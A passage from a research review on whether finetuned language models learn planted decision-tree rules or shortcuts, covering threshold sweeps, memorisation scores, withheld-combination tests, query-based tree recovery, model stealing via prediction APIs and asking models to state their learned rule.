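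*Nested Depth Generalization in Transformers* reports similar trouble with nested logical expressions. General-purpose models struggled with deep nesting, even after finetuning or when they wrote out their reasoning, because small errors spread through the later steps. Large models trained from scratch on many examples of limited depth did only slightly better than expected on deeper ones. Applying the model separately to each part of the expression helped considerably, but the model still made mistakes.

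Few of these experiments change one factor at a time:

| Experiment | What varied | What stayed fixed | What changed as a result or alongside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cahlik and colleagues, trees of several depths | Depth | Model and training procedure | Examples per leaf |
| Wang and colleagues, default settings | Depth | Model, amount of data and settings | Examples per leaf, number of fields and mix of rules |
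| Long and colleagues, lengths | Lengths of the training series | Model, rules, number of examples and updates | Amount of text |
| Long and colleagues, variety of data | Number of distinct starting examples | Model, rules and number of updates | Repetitions of each example |
| Tong and colleagues, collections | Depth and breadth together | Choice of models | Type of statement |

Tong and colleagues also compared models of different sizes on each collection, and the advantage of writing proofs on the broad collections was clearest in the larger models. For planted trees, the missing experiment would increase depth while keeping the number of examples per leaf constant.

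## Experiments that tell the rule from a shortcut

Random test inputs rarely expose a shortcut that nearly agrees with the planted tree, so researchers can learn much more by choosing the inputs themselves. The table shows five tests for the car tree, which allows up to $60,000 for a new car and $40,000 for a used one. The alternatives to the tree are the shortcut "buy anything up to $50,000" and a model that stores the cars it was trained on and copies the label of the most similar one.

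| Test | Input | The tree | The shortcut | Stored examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change one field | A used car at $45,000 becomes new | Don't, then buy | Buy both times | Often the same label both times |
| Sweep the price | $5,000 to $100,000 | Yes answers stop at $60,000 for new cars and $40,000 for used | Yes answers stop at $50,000 for both | Yes answers thin out around each limit |
| Withhold a combination | A used all-wheel-drive car at $45,000, after training without any such cars | Don't | Buy | Could go either way |
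| Leave the training range | A used car at $150,000 | Don't | Don't | Don't |
| Change the wording | A used car at $45,000 in an unfamiliar sentence | Don't | Buy | Don't if the model stored fields, a guess if it stored text |

### Changing one field

Changing a used car at $45,000 to a new one reverses the tree's label but not the shortcut's. Changing the car's colour is a useful control. It affects neither label, but it sometimes changes the answer of a model that compares whole cars with stored ones, because a different stored car becomes the closest match.

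The starting car matters because condition affects the label of only about a fifth of random cars. The researcher knows the tree, so they can pick cars from the price band where condition affects the label.

The test can also measure memorisation. *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, by Xie, Huang and colleagues, takes the problems a model solves, changes each one slightly so that the right answer changes, and counts how many the model now gets wrong. The memorisation score is that count divided by the total number of problems, solved or not.

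Suppose a researcher changes the condition of training cars priced between $40,000 and $60,000. A model that follows the tree scores 0, and a model that always keeps the old label scores 1. A model that has memorised individual cars and guesses on the rest scores about 0.5, and so does one that uses the $50,000 shortcut and has memorised its exceptions. The researcher can tell these last two apart by their mistakes. The guessing model's mistakes are scattered, while the shortcut model is wrong on every car that ends up used and below $50,000 or new and above $50,000.

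Changing one field at a time shows which fields matter, but not exactly how they combine. For example, the additive shortcut with limits of $56,000 and $44,000 gives the same answers as the tree for the $45,000 car, whether the car is used or new.

### Sweeping a price across its threshold

In a threshold sweep, the researcher fixes the other nine fields, raises the price in steps of perhaps $1,000, and records the model's answers. Repeating this for many cars gives the share of yes answers at each price. New and used cars need separate plots, because in a combined plot a model that applies the tree perfectly would stay at 50% yes between $40,000 and $60,000 and appear to answer at random.

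The shortcut produces one drop at $50,000 in both plots, and the additive shortcut produces drops at $56,000 and $44,000. A model that copies the label of the most similar training car produces a gradual decline. By a rough calculation, if it considers only cars that match in all five two-valued fields and weighs the numeric fields equally, the closest of Pando's 100,000 training cars typically differs in price by about $6,000. The share of yes answers then falls from 90% to 10% over roughly $15,000. Such a model would still label about 95% of random cars correctly, so it would come close to passing Pando's filter without having learned any threshold.

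Two numbers describe the drop. In the formula

P(yes | *p*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>(*p* − *θ*)/*w*</sup>),

*θ* is the price *p* at which yes and no are equally likely, and *w* sets how gradual the drop is. The share falls from 90% to 10% over about 4.4*w*. If *w* is close to zero, the drop is a sharp step, and a step at the wrong price means the model has learned the wrong limit. A gradual drop centred on the right price means the model has roughly the right limit but applies it loosely.

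A slope can mean either that the model's answers are uncertain for every car near the limit, or that the model applies a sharp limit that varies from car to car, for instance because horsepower wrongly shifts it. Plotting each car separately shows which is happening.

The researcher should also record the probability of "yes", not just the answer. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proves that a measure with a cut-off can jump while the underlying score changes gradually. Even if the probability of "yes" falls smoothly with price, the more likely answer flips at a single price, so a test that counts only that answer can't detect uncertainty centred on the right limit. A limit that varies between cars lowers accuracy, but the model can still pass a 95% cut-off when the limit varies over a range of about $15,000.

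Errors cluster near the limit even when the model has learned the right kind of rule. If the correct limit for used cars is $40,000 and the model has learned $43,000, all its mistakes on used cars fall between those two prices. If it misreads each price slightly, only prices close to the limit end up on the wrong side. Mistakes far from any limit are stronger evidence of a different rule.

Each sweep covers only one kind of car. If price is the last question on every path of a depth-4 tree, there can be eight different price limits, each needing its own sweep. Sweeps also can't distinguish a model that branches from one that gets the same labels by subtraction.

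### How language models compare numbers

Language models, like people, compare two numbers less accurately the closer the numbers are. In *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026), a model with 8,192 examples in its input picked the larger of two three-digit numbers 97% of the time when one was half the other. It was right 68% of the time when they differed by a fifteenth, which would be a difference of about $2,700 on $40,000.

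Crude cues may explain some of these errors. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models on questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. Accuracy fell sharply when the two quantities were close. In close comparisons of metric lengths, the true difference in length explained only 2% of the variation in how strongly one of the models preferred each answer. Two simple cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger, together explained 76%. This resembles an additive shortcut over fields, which is reliable only when its parts favour the same answer.

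*What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) finds that models judge how similar two numbers are partly by numerical distance and partly by the similarity of their written digits. $39,999 is close to $40,001 in value but shares no digits with it, while $49,001 is $9,000 away from $40,001 but differs in only one digit.

A model could pass Pando's filter without learning a threshold precisely. Suppose a tree's only rule is to buy a car if its price is at most $52,500. A model could answer "buy" to all four-digit prices and to five-digit prices beginning with 1, 2, 3 or 4. It would be wrong only on cars priced between $50,000 and $52,500, about 2.6% of the total, which is few enough to pass the filter. Sweeping the price would reveal the shortcut, because the model's answer would change at $50,000 instead of $52,500.

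In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) tested seven open models with seven or eight billion parameters. The models compared numbers in the same notation perfectly, but were right only 50% to 70% of the time on questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. A simple classifier trained on the models' internal values found the larger number over 90% of the time. Ordinary finetuning raised the models' average accuracy from 57% to 92%, so they could learn to use information they already had. The task is slightly different with a planted tree, because the input contains only one of the two numbers, the price, and the model has to get the limit from its weights.

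*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) comes closer to a threshold sweep. It gave open models the probability that an answer was correct and the minimum probability at which they should give it. The models' chance of answering rose gradually instead of jumping at a threshold. Even at the steepest slope the paper reports, a model with an effective threshold of 50% would answer about 30% of the time when the stated probability was 30%, and only about 70% of the time when it was 70%. When the required probability rose by 40 points, the effective thresholds of two model families rose by only 7 to 31 points.

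Strong models can be much more precise. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) tested recent models on cases that break a physical limit by small margins. Claude Opus 5.5 rejected all 70 flawed cases, including some only 0.01% over the limit, equivalent to $4 on a limit of $40,000. Claude Fable 5.1 rejected 43 of 66 cases in one group, and did better as the margin grew. A model's answers therefore don't have to change gradually around a limit, although these models worked with known limits instead of inferring them from labels.

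### Withholding part of the tree

Withholding a whole leaf from training is often an unfair test. Suppose the training data contain no used cars above $40,000. "Buy anything up to $60,000" then fits every remaining example and is simpler than the tree. A model that buys a used car at $55,000 has generalized reasonably from incomplete data. In Pando, the leaf labels are random, so examples at other leaves give almost no information about a missing one. The model's answer at a withheld leaf shows which rule it defaults to when the data fit more than one.

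A fairer test withholds a combination whose answer can be worked out from the other examples, such as used cars with all-wheel drive. The training examples still show that drivetrain makes no difference among new cars, and they include the price limit for used cars with front-wheel drive. For a withheld car at $45,000, the tree gives "don't buy" and the $50,000 shortcut gives "buy". A model that copies stored cars could copy its answer from either new cars with all-wheel drive or used cars without it, as in the partial-exposure test of Dasgupta and colleagues.

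Leaving out these cars also turns all-wheel drive into a cue for the label "buy". The only cars with all-wheel drive left in the training data are new, so 58% of them have that label, compared with 47% of the other cars. A model that fails may have learned this cue only because the researcher introduced it. Training a second model on the full data shows whether leaving out the cars caused the failure. This is the only one of the five tests that needs new training runs.

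### Using numbers outside the training range

All three models in the table answer "don't buy" for a car priced at $150,000. That price is above both the tree's limits and the shortcut's, and the most expensive cars in the training data are all labeled "don't buy." A right answer is therefore weak evidence that the model learned the tree.

The test is better at catching digit cues. Almost no training car has a six-digit price, because Pando's range ends at exactly $100,000. A model that relies on the first digit might treat $150,000 like $15,000 and buy the car. It is also useful to try extreme values in irrelevant fields. For example, raising the horsepower of a used $45,000 car to 900 shouldn't change the model's answer. If it does, the model may be using horsepower, or the strange number may have disrupted how it reads the rest of the sentence.

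### Changing the wording

Rewording a description leaves the fields unchanged, so neither the tree's answer nor the shortcut's changes. This test detects models that rely on phrases, the position of the price or remembered sentences. It can't show whether a model that correctly reads the fields also combines them as the tree does.

A failure is also ambiguous. A model that fails when $45,000 is written as "4.5 × 10⁴ dollars" may have learned the rule but be unable to read the other notation, which the models in Yuchi and colleagues' experiments often struggled to use. It is better to start with small changes, such as moving the price to the front of the sentence, and to change the notation in a separate test.

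Pando's comparison of three training formats measures how well an investigator, itself a language model, can predict a finetuned model's answers. It doesn't test whether the finetuned model learned the rule or a shortcut. The percentages below show how often the investigator predicted correctly after seeing ten labelled examples, for car models trained without rationales. In the last column, the investigator also had the output of RelP, a method that scores how much each part of the input contributed to the answer.

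| Training format | Test format | Examples only (%) | With RelP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 sentence templates | One sentence format absent from training | 74.4 | 80.7 |
| One sentence format | The same format | 74.2 | 76.4 |
| Lists of fields | Lists of fields | 71.6 | 76.8 |

Zhong and colleagues used the comparison to check the ranking of investigators, which stayed mostly the same, although the benefit of RelP varied from about two points to six. The percentages aren't the models' accuracy on the tree. The comparison also doesn't show whether a model keeps its rule when the wording changes, because the models in the last two rows were only given their training format. Pando's evidence on that point comes from its accuracy filter. Most models trained on varied sentences passed the filter when tested on an unfamiliar sentence. A direct test would give the same model all three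 formats.

### Nested sentences

Studies of other tasks have tested models on cases where a familiar pattern conflicts with the rule. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) uses sentences with clauses inside clauses, such as "The cat that the dog chased meowed", and adds another clause at each level of difficulty. Half the sentences describe plausible events, and the other half have the same grammatical structure but describe implausible ones, such as a mailman seating a waiter.

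Without extended reasoning, the accuracy of DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from around 80% at level 1 to between 24% and 52% at level 6. Plausibility made little difference at levels 1 and 2. From level 3, the models did better on plausible sentences than on implausible ones, and the gap grew to more than nine percentage points by level 6. Claude's gap was largest on the easiest questions, such as who did what. At level 6, it got 81% of these right for plausible sentences and 43% for implausible ones.

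Models seem to rely on knowledge of the world when the grammar becomes too hard to follow. This knowledge could also mislead them. On questions about the consequences of an action, they scored slightly higher with implausible sentences (20%) than with plausible ones (15%). Extended reasoning raised Claude's score from 43% to 92%, so the failure wasn't due to a fixed limit on what it could parse.

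The two sets of sentences also use different words. In the printed examples, the implausible ones have more verbs followed by a preposition, as in "whistled at taxied", which may make them harder to parse regardless of plausibility.

Madhusudan and colleagues prompted these models without finetuning them on the sentences. Their results therefore concern what the models had already learned about grammar and the world, and a model finetuned on 100,000 labelled cars may behave differently. A similar experiment with planted trees could use two models, one trained on a tree and the other on the same tree with every label reversed. The trees would have the same depth, rank and thresholds, but one model would learn to buy cheap cars and the other to buy expensive ones. If the gap between the two models widened with depth, that would suggest that prior knowledge fills in for parts of the tree the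 model hasn't learned.

Prompted models can follow rules that conflict with familiar patterns. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of invented languages whose rules conflict with ordinary usage, but no examples of the output. For every rule, at least one model clearly followed it, although performance varied widely.

### The same logic problems, sampled differently

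Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) found a strong shortcut without changing the type of problem. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, they trained BERT, an early language model, to decide whether a statement follows from a list of facts and if-then rules. They generated some problems by drawing the facts and rules first and then working out the answers, and others by assigning the answers first and then drawing facts and rules that fit them. Either method can produce any problem in the set.

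BERT did well on problems generated the same way as its training problems, but badly on problems generated a different way. After training on problems from the first method, it solved 95.5% of those that needed six reasoning steps, but only 57.3% of six-step problems from the second method. When trained on a mixture of the two, it scored 95.6% on the mixture, but accuracy fell to 55.2% on problems from a slightly changed version of the second method. Limited capacity doesn't explain these failures, because Zhang and colleagues were able to set BERT's weights by hand so that it solved every problem.

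One of the statistical features BERT used was the number of rules in a problem. More rules give more ways to prove a statement, and in the first dataset the answer was "true" for 93% of problems with 80 rules. When the researchers removed this pattern from most of the training data, accuracy on six-step problems from the other source rose from 57.3% to 68.1%. Removing several such features at once would have required many more problems to choose from, at least 56 times as many for one combination of three features.

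The same approach works on the car tree. A researcher can keep the fields and wording the same and draw only cars priced between $40,000 and $60,000. The shortcut's accuracy then falls from 89% to 50%, while the tree's stays at 100%.

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) used planted shortcuts to show that newer models still have this problem. But broader data can help. More varied starting examples, which helped Long and colleagues' small model predict outcomes, also raised its accuracy at identifying allowed actions from 39.0% to 61.8%. This is evidence that the model learned the rule better, but it doesn't show that the model would pass the test BERT failed, which requires examples generated in a new way.

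### Knights and knaves

Xie and colleagues developed their memorisation score for puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The solver has to work out which each person is from what they all say. They finetuned Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini on up to 1,000 puzzles of each size, and then changed either the logic or the wording of a training puzzle.

On training puzzles with eight people, the memorisation score reached about 50%. Changes to the logic generally exposed more memorisation than changes to the wording, so testing only with reworded puzzles would have underestimated it. In one exception, the rewording reversed the roles so that knights lied, and accuracy was close to zero. The models may have relied on the usual meaning of "knight", which would reflect prior knowledge more than memory of particular puzzles.

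Memorisation and generalisation also grew together. As training continued, the memorisation score rose even though the model failed the changed versions of a smaller share of the puzzles it had solved. This is possible because the score also depends on how many puzzles the model solves. A model that solves half the puzzles and fails the changed versions of 60% of those scores 30%. If it later solves all the puzzles and fails 50% of the changed versions, it scores 50%.

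Other tests also suggested that the models had learned something general. Training on puzzles of one size usually improved accuracy on other sizes. GPT-4o mini solved almost no eight-person puzzles at first, but after training on the answers to 10,000 of them, without any reasoning steps, it solved 52% of new ones.

Later work helps explain how both can be true. The small transformer that Du and colleagues trained in 2025 still calculated sums for which it had memorised wrong answers. A model may also fail on changed examples because it had to learn many other rules at once, as in Long and colleagues' experiments, rather than because it can't learn such rules.

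### Tests that Pando does not report

Pando reports changing the wording as part of the accuracy filter for its finetuned tree models. It also describes changing one field at a time, but the resulting scores may describe the planted rule rather than the models.

Pando does not report a threshold sweep, a test with a withheld leaf or combination, or a test on numbers outside the training range, so it is unclear whether a model with 96% accuracy has a slightly misplaced limit, applies the right limit imprecisely, or lacks part of the tree. The models are public, so anyone could run the sweeps. Testing 100 new and 100 used cars at prices $1,000 apart would take about 19,000 short queries per model.

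## Recovering the tree from the model's answers

An outside investigator doesn't know the planted tree, so they can't pick inputs where the tree and a shortcut give different answers. In Pando's main experiments, the investigator has to work out the rule from the model's answers to ten randomly chosen inputs.

### Ten answers and a written rule

For each finetuned model, Zhong and colleagues prepare 100 test inputs, half with the label "yes" and half with "no". A program picks ten at random and records the model's answers. Two other language models then do the investigator's work:

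1. GPT-5.1 receives the ten inputs, written as lists of fields, with the answers. The prompt asks for the decision rule in as few words as possible, with specific thresholds, and recommends Occam's razor. It doesn't mention that the rule is a tree.
2. GPT-4.1 receives only the written rule and one of the other 90 inputs at a time, and answers yes or no.

The score is the share of the 90 inputs on which GPT-4.1 gives the same answer as the finetuned model. GPT-4.1 never sees the ten examples, so the rule has to be clear without them. This score is both the investigator's held-out accuracy and the rule's fidelity.

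One published example shows how ten answers can be enough. The model said yes to cars with a fuel economy of 25, 27, 29 and 30 miles per gallon, and no to cars with 35, 45, 55, 55, 58 and 59. No other single field separates the two groups. GPT-5.1 wrote that the answer is yes up to 32 miles per gallon, which was right for 97% of the remaining cars. In this case GPT-5.1 also had scores for how much each field influenced the output, but the answers alone identify the same field.

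Zhong and colleagues compare GPT-5.1 with two simpler methods that don't use a language model. The first, nearest neighbour, gives each of the 90 inputs the label of the most similar of the ten labelled inputs. The second draws 200,000 random trees, 50,000 for each depth from 1 to 4, and discards every tree that gets any of the ten labels wrong. The remaining trees vote on the label for each of the 90 inputs. If fewer than five trees remain, every input gets whichever label is more common among the ten.

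The table shows the average scores in per cent for models trained without rationales.

| Method | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 with answers only | 94.4 | 83.9 | 64.5 | 57.2 |
| Nearest neighbour | 72.8 | 67.4 | 61.1 | 59.0 |
| Vote over consistent trees | 97.3 | 86.6 | 66.2 | 58.2 |

Guessing would score 50%. Always giving the more common label among the ten does slightly worse, at about 48%, because the test set is balanced. For example, if six of the ten answers are yes, only 44 of the other 90 are.

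Writing a rule works far better than copying the nearest example at depth 1, but has no advantage at depth 4, where all three methods are within two points of each other.

### Why recovery gets so much harder

Ten queries can't reach every leaf of a deep tree. If each of the 2<sup>*d*</sup> leaves receives an equal share of the inputs, the chance that ten random queries all miss a particular leaf is

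(1 − 1/2<sup>*d*</sup>)<sup>10</sup>.

This is also the average share of leaves they miss. An investigator who already knew every field and threshold, and needed only the labels at the leaves, would correctly label every leaf they had seen and guess half of the others correctly. The table compares this hypothetical investigator with GPT-5.1.

| Depth | Leaves missed (%) | Score with fields and thresholds known (%) | Score with label balance also known (%) | GPT-5.1 with answers only (%) |
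|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 100 | 100 | 94.4 |
| 2 | 5.6 | 97 | 100 | 83.9 |
| 3 | 26 | 87 | 93 | 64.5 |
| 4 | 52 | 74 | 78 | 57.2 |

The fourth column is higher because the balance rule determines some of the missing labels. At depth 3, for example, exactly four of the eight leaves must be "yes", so an investigator who has seen four "yes" leaves knows the rest are "no". Even with this rule, no investigator could expect to score much above 78% at depth 4.

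A real investigator also has to find the thresholds. Suppose a tree has a single question about a numeric field, with the threshold at the median. If the inputs are ranked on a scale from 0 to 1, the threshold is at 0.5. With ten randomly chosen inputs labelled, the nearest one below the threshold is at distance *L* and the nearest one above is at distance *R*, each 1/11 on average. The investigator only knows that the threshold is between these two inputs, so the natural guess is halfway. That guess is off by |*R* − *L*|/2, which averages 1/22, so the expected error is about 4.5 percentage points.

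A field with two values has no threshold to find. Half of Pando's fields are numeric, so an investigator who always knew the right field would average about 97.7% at depth 1. The vote nearly matches this at 97.3%. GPT-5.1 scores about three points less, perhaps because it sometimes picks the wrong field. By a rough calculation, an irrelevant field also separates the ten labels in about one in ten depth-1 trees.

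Deeper trees leave fewer labels for each threshold. At depth 2, about five labels reach each of the lower questions, and the expected error rises to 1/12, or 8% of the inputs at that question. At depth 4, a question at the bottom receives 1.25 labels on average, too few to place a threshold. An investigator who knew that Pando puts its thresholds near the median could guess the median, but this information isn't in the prompt.

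Finding the fields is probably the biggest obstacle. Ten yes/no answers have only 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 possible outcomes, so they can distinguish at most 1,024 rules. If the investigator knows all the thresholds, every branch uses the same threshold for a given field, and each question splits the inputs evenly, Pando's design allows 20 rules at depth 1, 110 at depth 2, 7,070 at depth 3 and about 7.5 million at depth 4. The largest drop in GPT-5.1's score comes between depths 2 and 3, where the number of rules passes 1,024.

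The vote has the same problem. A random tree unrelated to the planted one matches all ten labels about once in 1,024 tries, so roughly 200 such trees survive. At depth 1, nearly correct trees outnumber or at least balance them, and the votes of these nearly correct trees agree with each other. At depth 4, the program draws only 50,000 trees from millions of possible rules, so it is very unlikely to draw the right one, and the unrelated trees decide the vote.

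GPT-5.1's written rules are consistent with this explanation. Its field F1, which measures how well it names the right fields, falls from 92.5 at depth 1 to 75.5, 44.5 and 34.0 at depths 2, 3 and 4. Judging by the precision and recall that Zhong and colleagues report, the rules include about two fields on average at depths 3 and 4. At depth 4, about half of the named fields are right, hardly better than the 40% expected from picking fields at random.

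The prompt probably contributes to these short rules, because it asks for a concise rule and some tree over just two fields fits almost any ten labels if the thresholds can be anywhere. Zhong and colleagues give an example from a depth-3 tree that uses colour, horsepower and drivetrain. GPT-5.1, again with scores for the fields, answered that the label is "yes" only for white cars with front-wheel drive. These make up a quarter of all cars, while half the test inputs have the label "yes". If the rule was right about that quarter, it missed the other half of the "yes" cars and should have scored 75%, which matches its actual score.

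### What the falling scores don't show

Every model in the experiment had already passed the 95% filter on new inputs, so the fall from 94% to 57% does not mean that the models memorised answers for the deep trees. When GPT-5.1 failed to find the rule at depth 4, the finetuned model was still applying that rule correctly to more than 95% of new inputs.

The scores mainly measure how much the investigator can learn from ten labels. Replacing the model's labels with the planted tree's would typically leave more than 95% of them unchanged, and the limits calculated above would still apply. A model that had stored the right label for every possible car would produce the same curve as a model that had learned the rule.

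GPT-5.1's reasoning doesn't seem to be the main limitation either. The vote uses the fact that the rule is a tree of depth 1 to 4 and tests many thousands of candidates, yet it beats GPT-5.1 by only one to three points at each depth.

More queries should help considerably. With 50 random queries, an investigator would miss only 4% of the leaves at depth 4, and the limit for an investigator who already knew the fields and thresholds would rise from 74% to 98%. Zhong and colleagues repeated the test with 3, 5, 20 and 50 queries, and all methods improved as the number grew. To test the explanation directly, a researcher could give GPT-5.1 the planted tree's own labels. If its scores still fell in the same way, the finetuned models could not be the cause of the drop.

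### Letting the investigator choose the inputs

Zhong and colleagues leave choosing the queries to future work, and observe that random queries often miss informative branches in deeper trees. Choosing queries would help most with finding thresholds. If an investigator knows that price matters, they can ask about a car in the middle of the price range, then in the middle of whichever half contains the threshold, and so on. Ten queries narrow a $95,000 range to about $93. With random queries, the investigator would need around 2,000 to do as well.

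Halving also finds a relevant field. The investigator takes one car that the model would buy and one that it wouldn't, and asks the model about a hybrid with half of its fields from each. The model's answer for the hybrid will differ from its answer for one of the original cars, so at least one field that differs between that car and the hybrid must matter. Repeating this with that pair narrows ten fields down to one in at most four queries.

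Parity rules are hard to learn from random examples but easy to recover when the investigator can choose which examples the model labels. Under a parity rule, changing the answer to any one relevant question always reverses the label. An investigator who knows the thresholds can therefore find every field in the rule with eleven queries, one for a starting car and one for each change to its ten fields.

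Learning theorists call a chosen input a membership query. Bshouty and Haddad-Zaknoon (2019), in *Adaptive Exact Learning of Decision Trees from Membership Queries*, consider trees of depth *d* over *n* two-valued fields. Any method that always finds the exact rule needs at least on the order of 2<sup>*d*</sup> log *n* queries. Their own randomised method needs roughly 2<sup>2*d*</sup> + 2<sup>*d*</sup> log *n*, with the first term also multiplied by a power of *d*. The number of queries depends mostly on the depth of the tree. It grows only logarithmically with the number of fields, so doubling the number of irrelevant fields adds few queries.

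An older method by Kushilevitz and Mansour uses the fact that any yes/no rule is a weighted sum of parities. It searches for the parities with non-zero weights, discarding whole groups at a time. According to *Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries* (2017), the randomised version needs on the order of 2<sup>6*d*</sup>*n* queries. For a depth-4 tree over ten two-valued fields, that expression comes to about 168 million, but the fields have only 1,024 possible combinations, so an investigator could just ask about every one. The guarantee is useful when there are thousands of fields.

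The counting limit still applies when the investigator chooses the queries. Even with the thresholds known, it takes at least 13 yes/no answers to be sure of identifying any depth-3 rule in Pando, and at least 23 for any depth-4 rule. Ten well-chosen queries would improve the scores but couldn't guarantee the right rule. A few hundred would probably be enough. Finding a price limit to the dollar takes 17 queries if each one halves the remaining range, so even if all fifteen questions in a depth-4 tree were separate price limits, finding them would take only 255 queries once the investigator knew where to look.

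These methods assume that the answers follow a tree exactly. A finetuned model may be inconsistent near a threshold, and one wrong answer early in a halving search sends the investigator to the wrong half of the range. Repeating each query with different values in the irrelevant fields would reduce this risk, but it would require more queries.

### Telling the leaves apart

A service that uses a decision tree may return a confidence score with each label. Every input that ends at the same leaf gets the same score, so the score can identify the leaf. Tramèr and colleagues used this in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) to copy models that companies offer as paid online services.

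Their path-finding attack starts from one input and changes its fields one at a time. Suppose a service runs the car tree and answers "don't buy, 91%" for a used car at $45,000. The attacker lowers the price and sees the score change at $40,000. Raising the price or changing the colour has no effect. Changing the condition to new gives "buy, 93%". The attacker now knows that the first leaf covers used cars above $40,000, and has found other leaves to explore in the same way.

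The attacker would learn less from labels alone. A $35,000 car gets "buy" whether it is new or used, so the attacker couldn't tell that changing the car's condition had moved it to another leaf.

*I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of model stealing, reports that the attack copied regression trees, whose leaves hold numbers, with perfect fidelity because every leaf had its own identifier. It did worse on classification trees, where some leaves shared an identifier. Tramèr and colleagues also tried inputs with some fields left out, which reduced the number of queries to between 44 and 91 per parameter of the tree.

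The attack would be hard to use on a finetuned language model. The model's probability of "yes" can vary with the wording and with irrelevant fields, so two cars at the same leaf may get different scores. Pando's models are also rarely less than 95% confident, so there is little room for scores that distinguish one leaf from another. A true rationale would identify the leaf much better, but an investigator can't assume the model's rationales are true.

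### Fitting a tree to any model

An investigator can also fit a tree to a model that was never trained on a tree. Craven and Shavlik's program TREPAN did this for neural networks. Before adding a question, it could generate new inputs that reach that point in the tree and use the network to label them, so the lower questions didn't run out of data as they do when an investigator has only ten random labels.

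Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2021), in *Properly learning decision trees in almost polynomial time*, give a method that queries any yes/no function of two-valued fields and approximates it with a decision tree. The investigator sets the number of leaves, *s*, and a tolerance, *ε*. With high probability, the method returns a tree with *s* leaves whose rate of disagreement with the function is at most *ε* higher than that of the best tree of that size. The function doesn't have to be a tree itself, so the method suits a finetuned model that follows its planted tree only approximately.

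The method improves on a simpler one that builds the tree from the top, splitting at each point on the field with the most influence. A field's influence is how often giving it a new random value changes the label, which is also how Pando's field scores are measured. A known theorem guarantees that every small, balanced tree has an influential field. If a tree has 16 leaves and equal numbers of "yes" and "no" labels, it has at least one field whose influence is 12.5% or more.

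However, the most influential field isn't always the best one to ask about first. For some rules, the simpler method has to grow a far larger tree than necessary before it does noticeably better than guessing. Blanc and colleagues avoid this by trying several of the most influential fields at the top and keeping the one that leads to the best tree.

### What high fidelity can prove

A method that can fit a tree to any function will return a tree even if the model hasn't learned one. *Exact Learning via the Monotone Theory* (1993) proves that a learner can recover any yes/no function over yes/no fields as a decision tree, if it can query labels and receive counterexamples to the rules it proposes. A large enough tree can therefore reach 100% fidelity on any such function, even if the model computes it in a very different way from a tree.

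Suppose a model counts how many of a car's five two-valued fields have the preferred value, giving each field equal importance, and buys the car if at least three do. An investigator can reproduce its answers perfectly with a tree of depth 5 and 20 leaves, in which each path ends once three answers agree. A tree that starts with any of the five fields fits equally well, so the order of the questions comes from the investigator's method, not from the model. If the tree starts with brand, that isn't evidence that brand is the model's main consideration.

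In this example the tree at least gives the right answer for every car. A tree with fidelity slightly below 100% can be the wrong account of the model, which may compute a different function. For example, the planted car tree agrees on 95% to 96% of random cars with a model that only copies the labels of similar training cars, and also with the additive shortcut, which sets both price limits slightly wrong.

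Under strict conditions, high fidelity can prove that two rules are identical. *On Learning and Testing Decision Tree* (2021) shows that two trees of depth *d* over two-valued fields either agree everywhere or disagree on at least 1/2<sup>*d*</sup> of all possible inputs. If an investigator knew that the model computed some tree of depth 4, and a recovered depth-4 tree agreed with the model on more than 93.75% of all possible inputs, the recovered tree would be exactly right.

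Relying on the guarantee requires knowing in advance that the model computes a shallow tree, which is usually part of what the investigator wants to find out. The guarantee also fails for numeric fields, because two trees whose price limits differ by one dollar give the same answer for almost every input.

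## Asking the model to state its rule

An investigator could also skip the reconstruction and ask the model how it decides. Unlike the labels, the reply might settle whether the model has learned anything like the planted rule or just produces the same answers.

### From a statement to a learned rule

Suppose a researcher finetunes a model on labels from the car tree, without rationales, and asks for the rule in a new conversation. The model replies that it buys new cars up to $60,000 and used ones up to $40,000. No training example mentions either limit, since each shows only one car and its label. The model would have had to combine evidence from many examples during training to give this reply, so it seems to have internalised the rule.

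A correctly stated rule is convincing evidence only if the model must have learned it from finetuning. Otherwise, the model could guess from common sense that new cars have a higher limit, or work out the rule from labelled examples in the prompt. A researcher can rule out both by choosing the rule at random and leaving examples out of the prompt. A harder problem is that the model may state the rule and label cases through unrelated processes. It could know the limits well enough to state them and still use a shortcut to choose labels.

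A failure to state the rule proves even less. Most people speak their first language correctly without being able to list its grammatical rules, and a model may likewise apply a tree it can't describe.

### Defining a function from single examples

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran an early version of this test on GPT-3.5. They gave random names to 19 arithmetic functions and finetuned the model on examples that mostly showed one input to a function and the resulting output. When they asked what a named function computes, the model could define most of the simple ones, such as *x* + 14. It also did well on a separate set of functions with larger constants, such as *x* + 883, but it struggled with functions that combine multiplication and addition.

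To check that the model wasn't just repeating one definition, they asked the same question about the other functions and counted how often that definition came up. A model that guessed among the 19 definitions would be right about 5% of the time.

The definitions are more informative than the model's accuracy on the training task. Each function had only 198 possible inputs, and the model saw each one about 13 times, so it could have predicted the outputs from a memorised table. When asked for a definition, it could still have recalled parts of such a table and worked out the function then. Treutlein and colleagues think this is unlikely, because the model did worse when they put up to 200 training examples in the prompt instead of finetuning on them. That seems reasonable, although recalling examples from the weights may not work the same way as reading them in a prompt.

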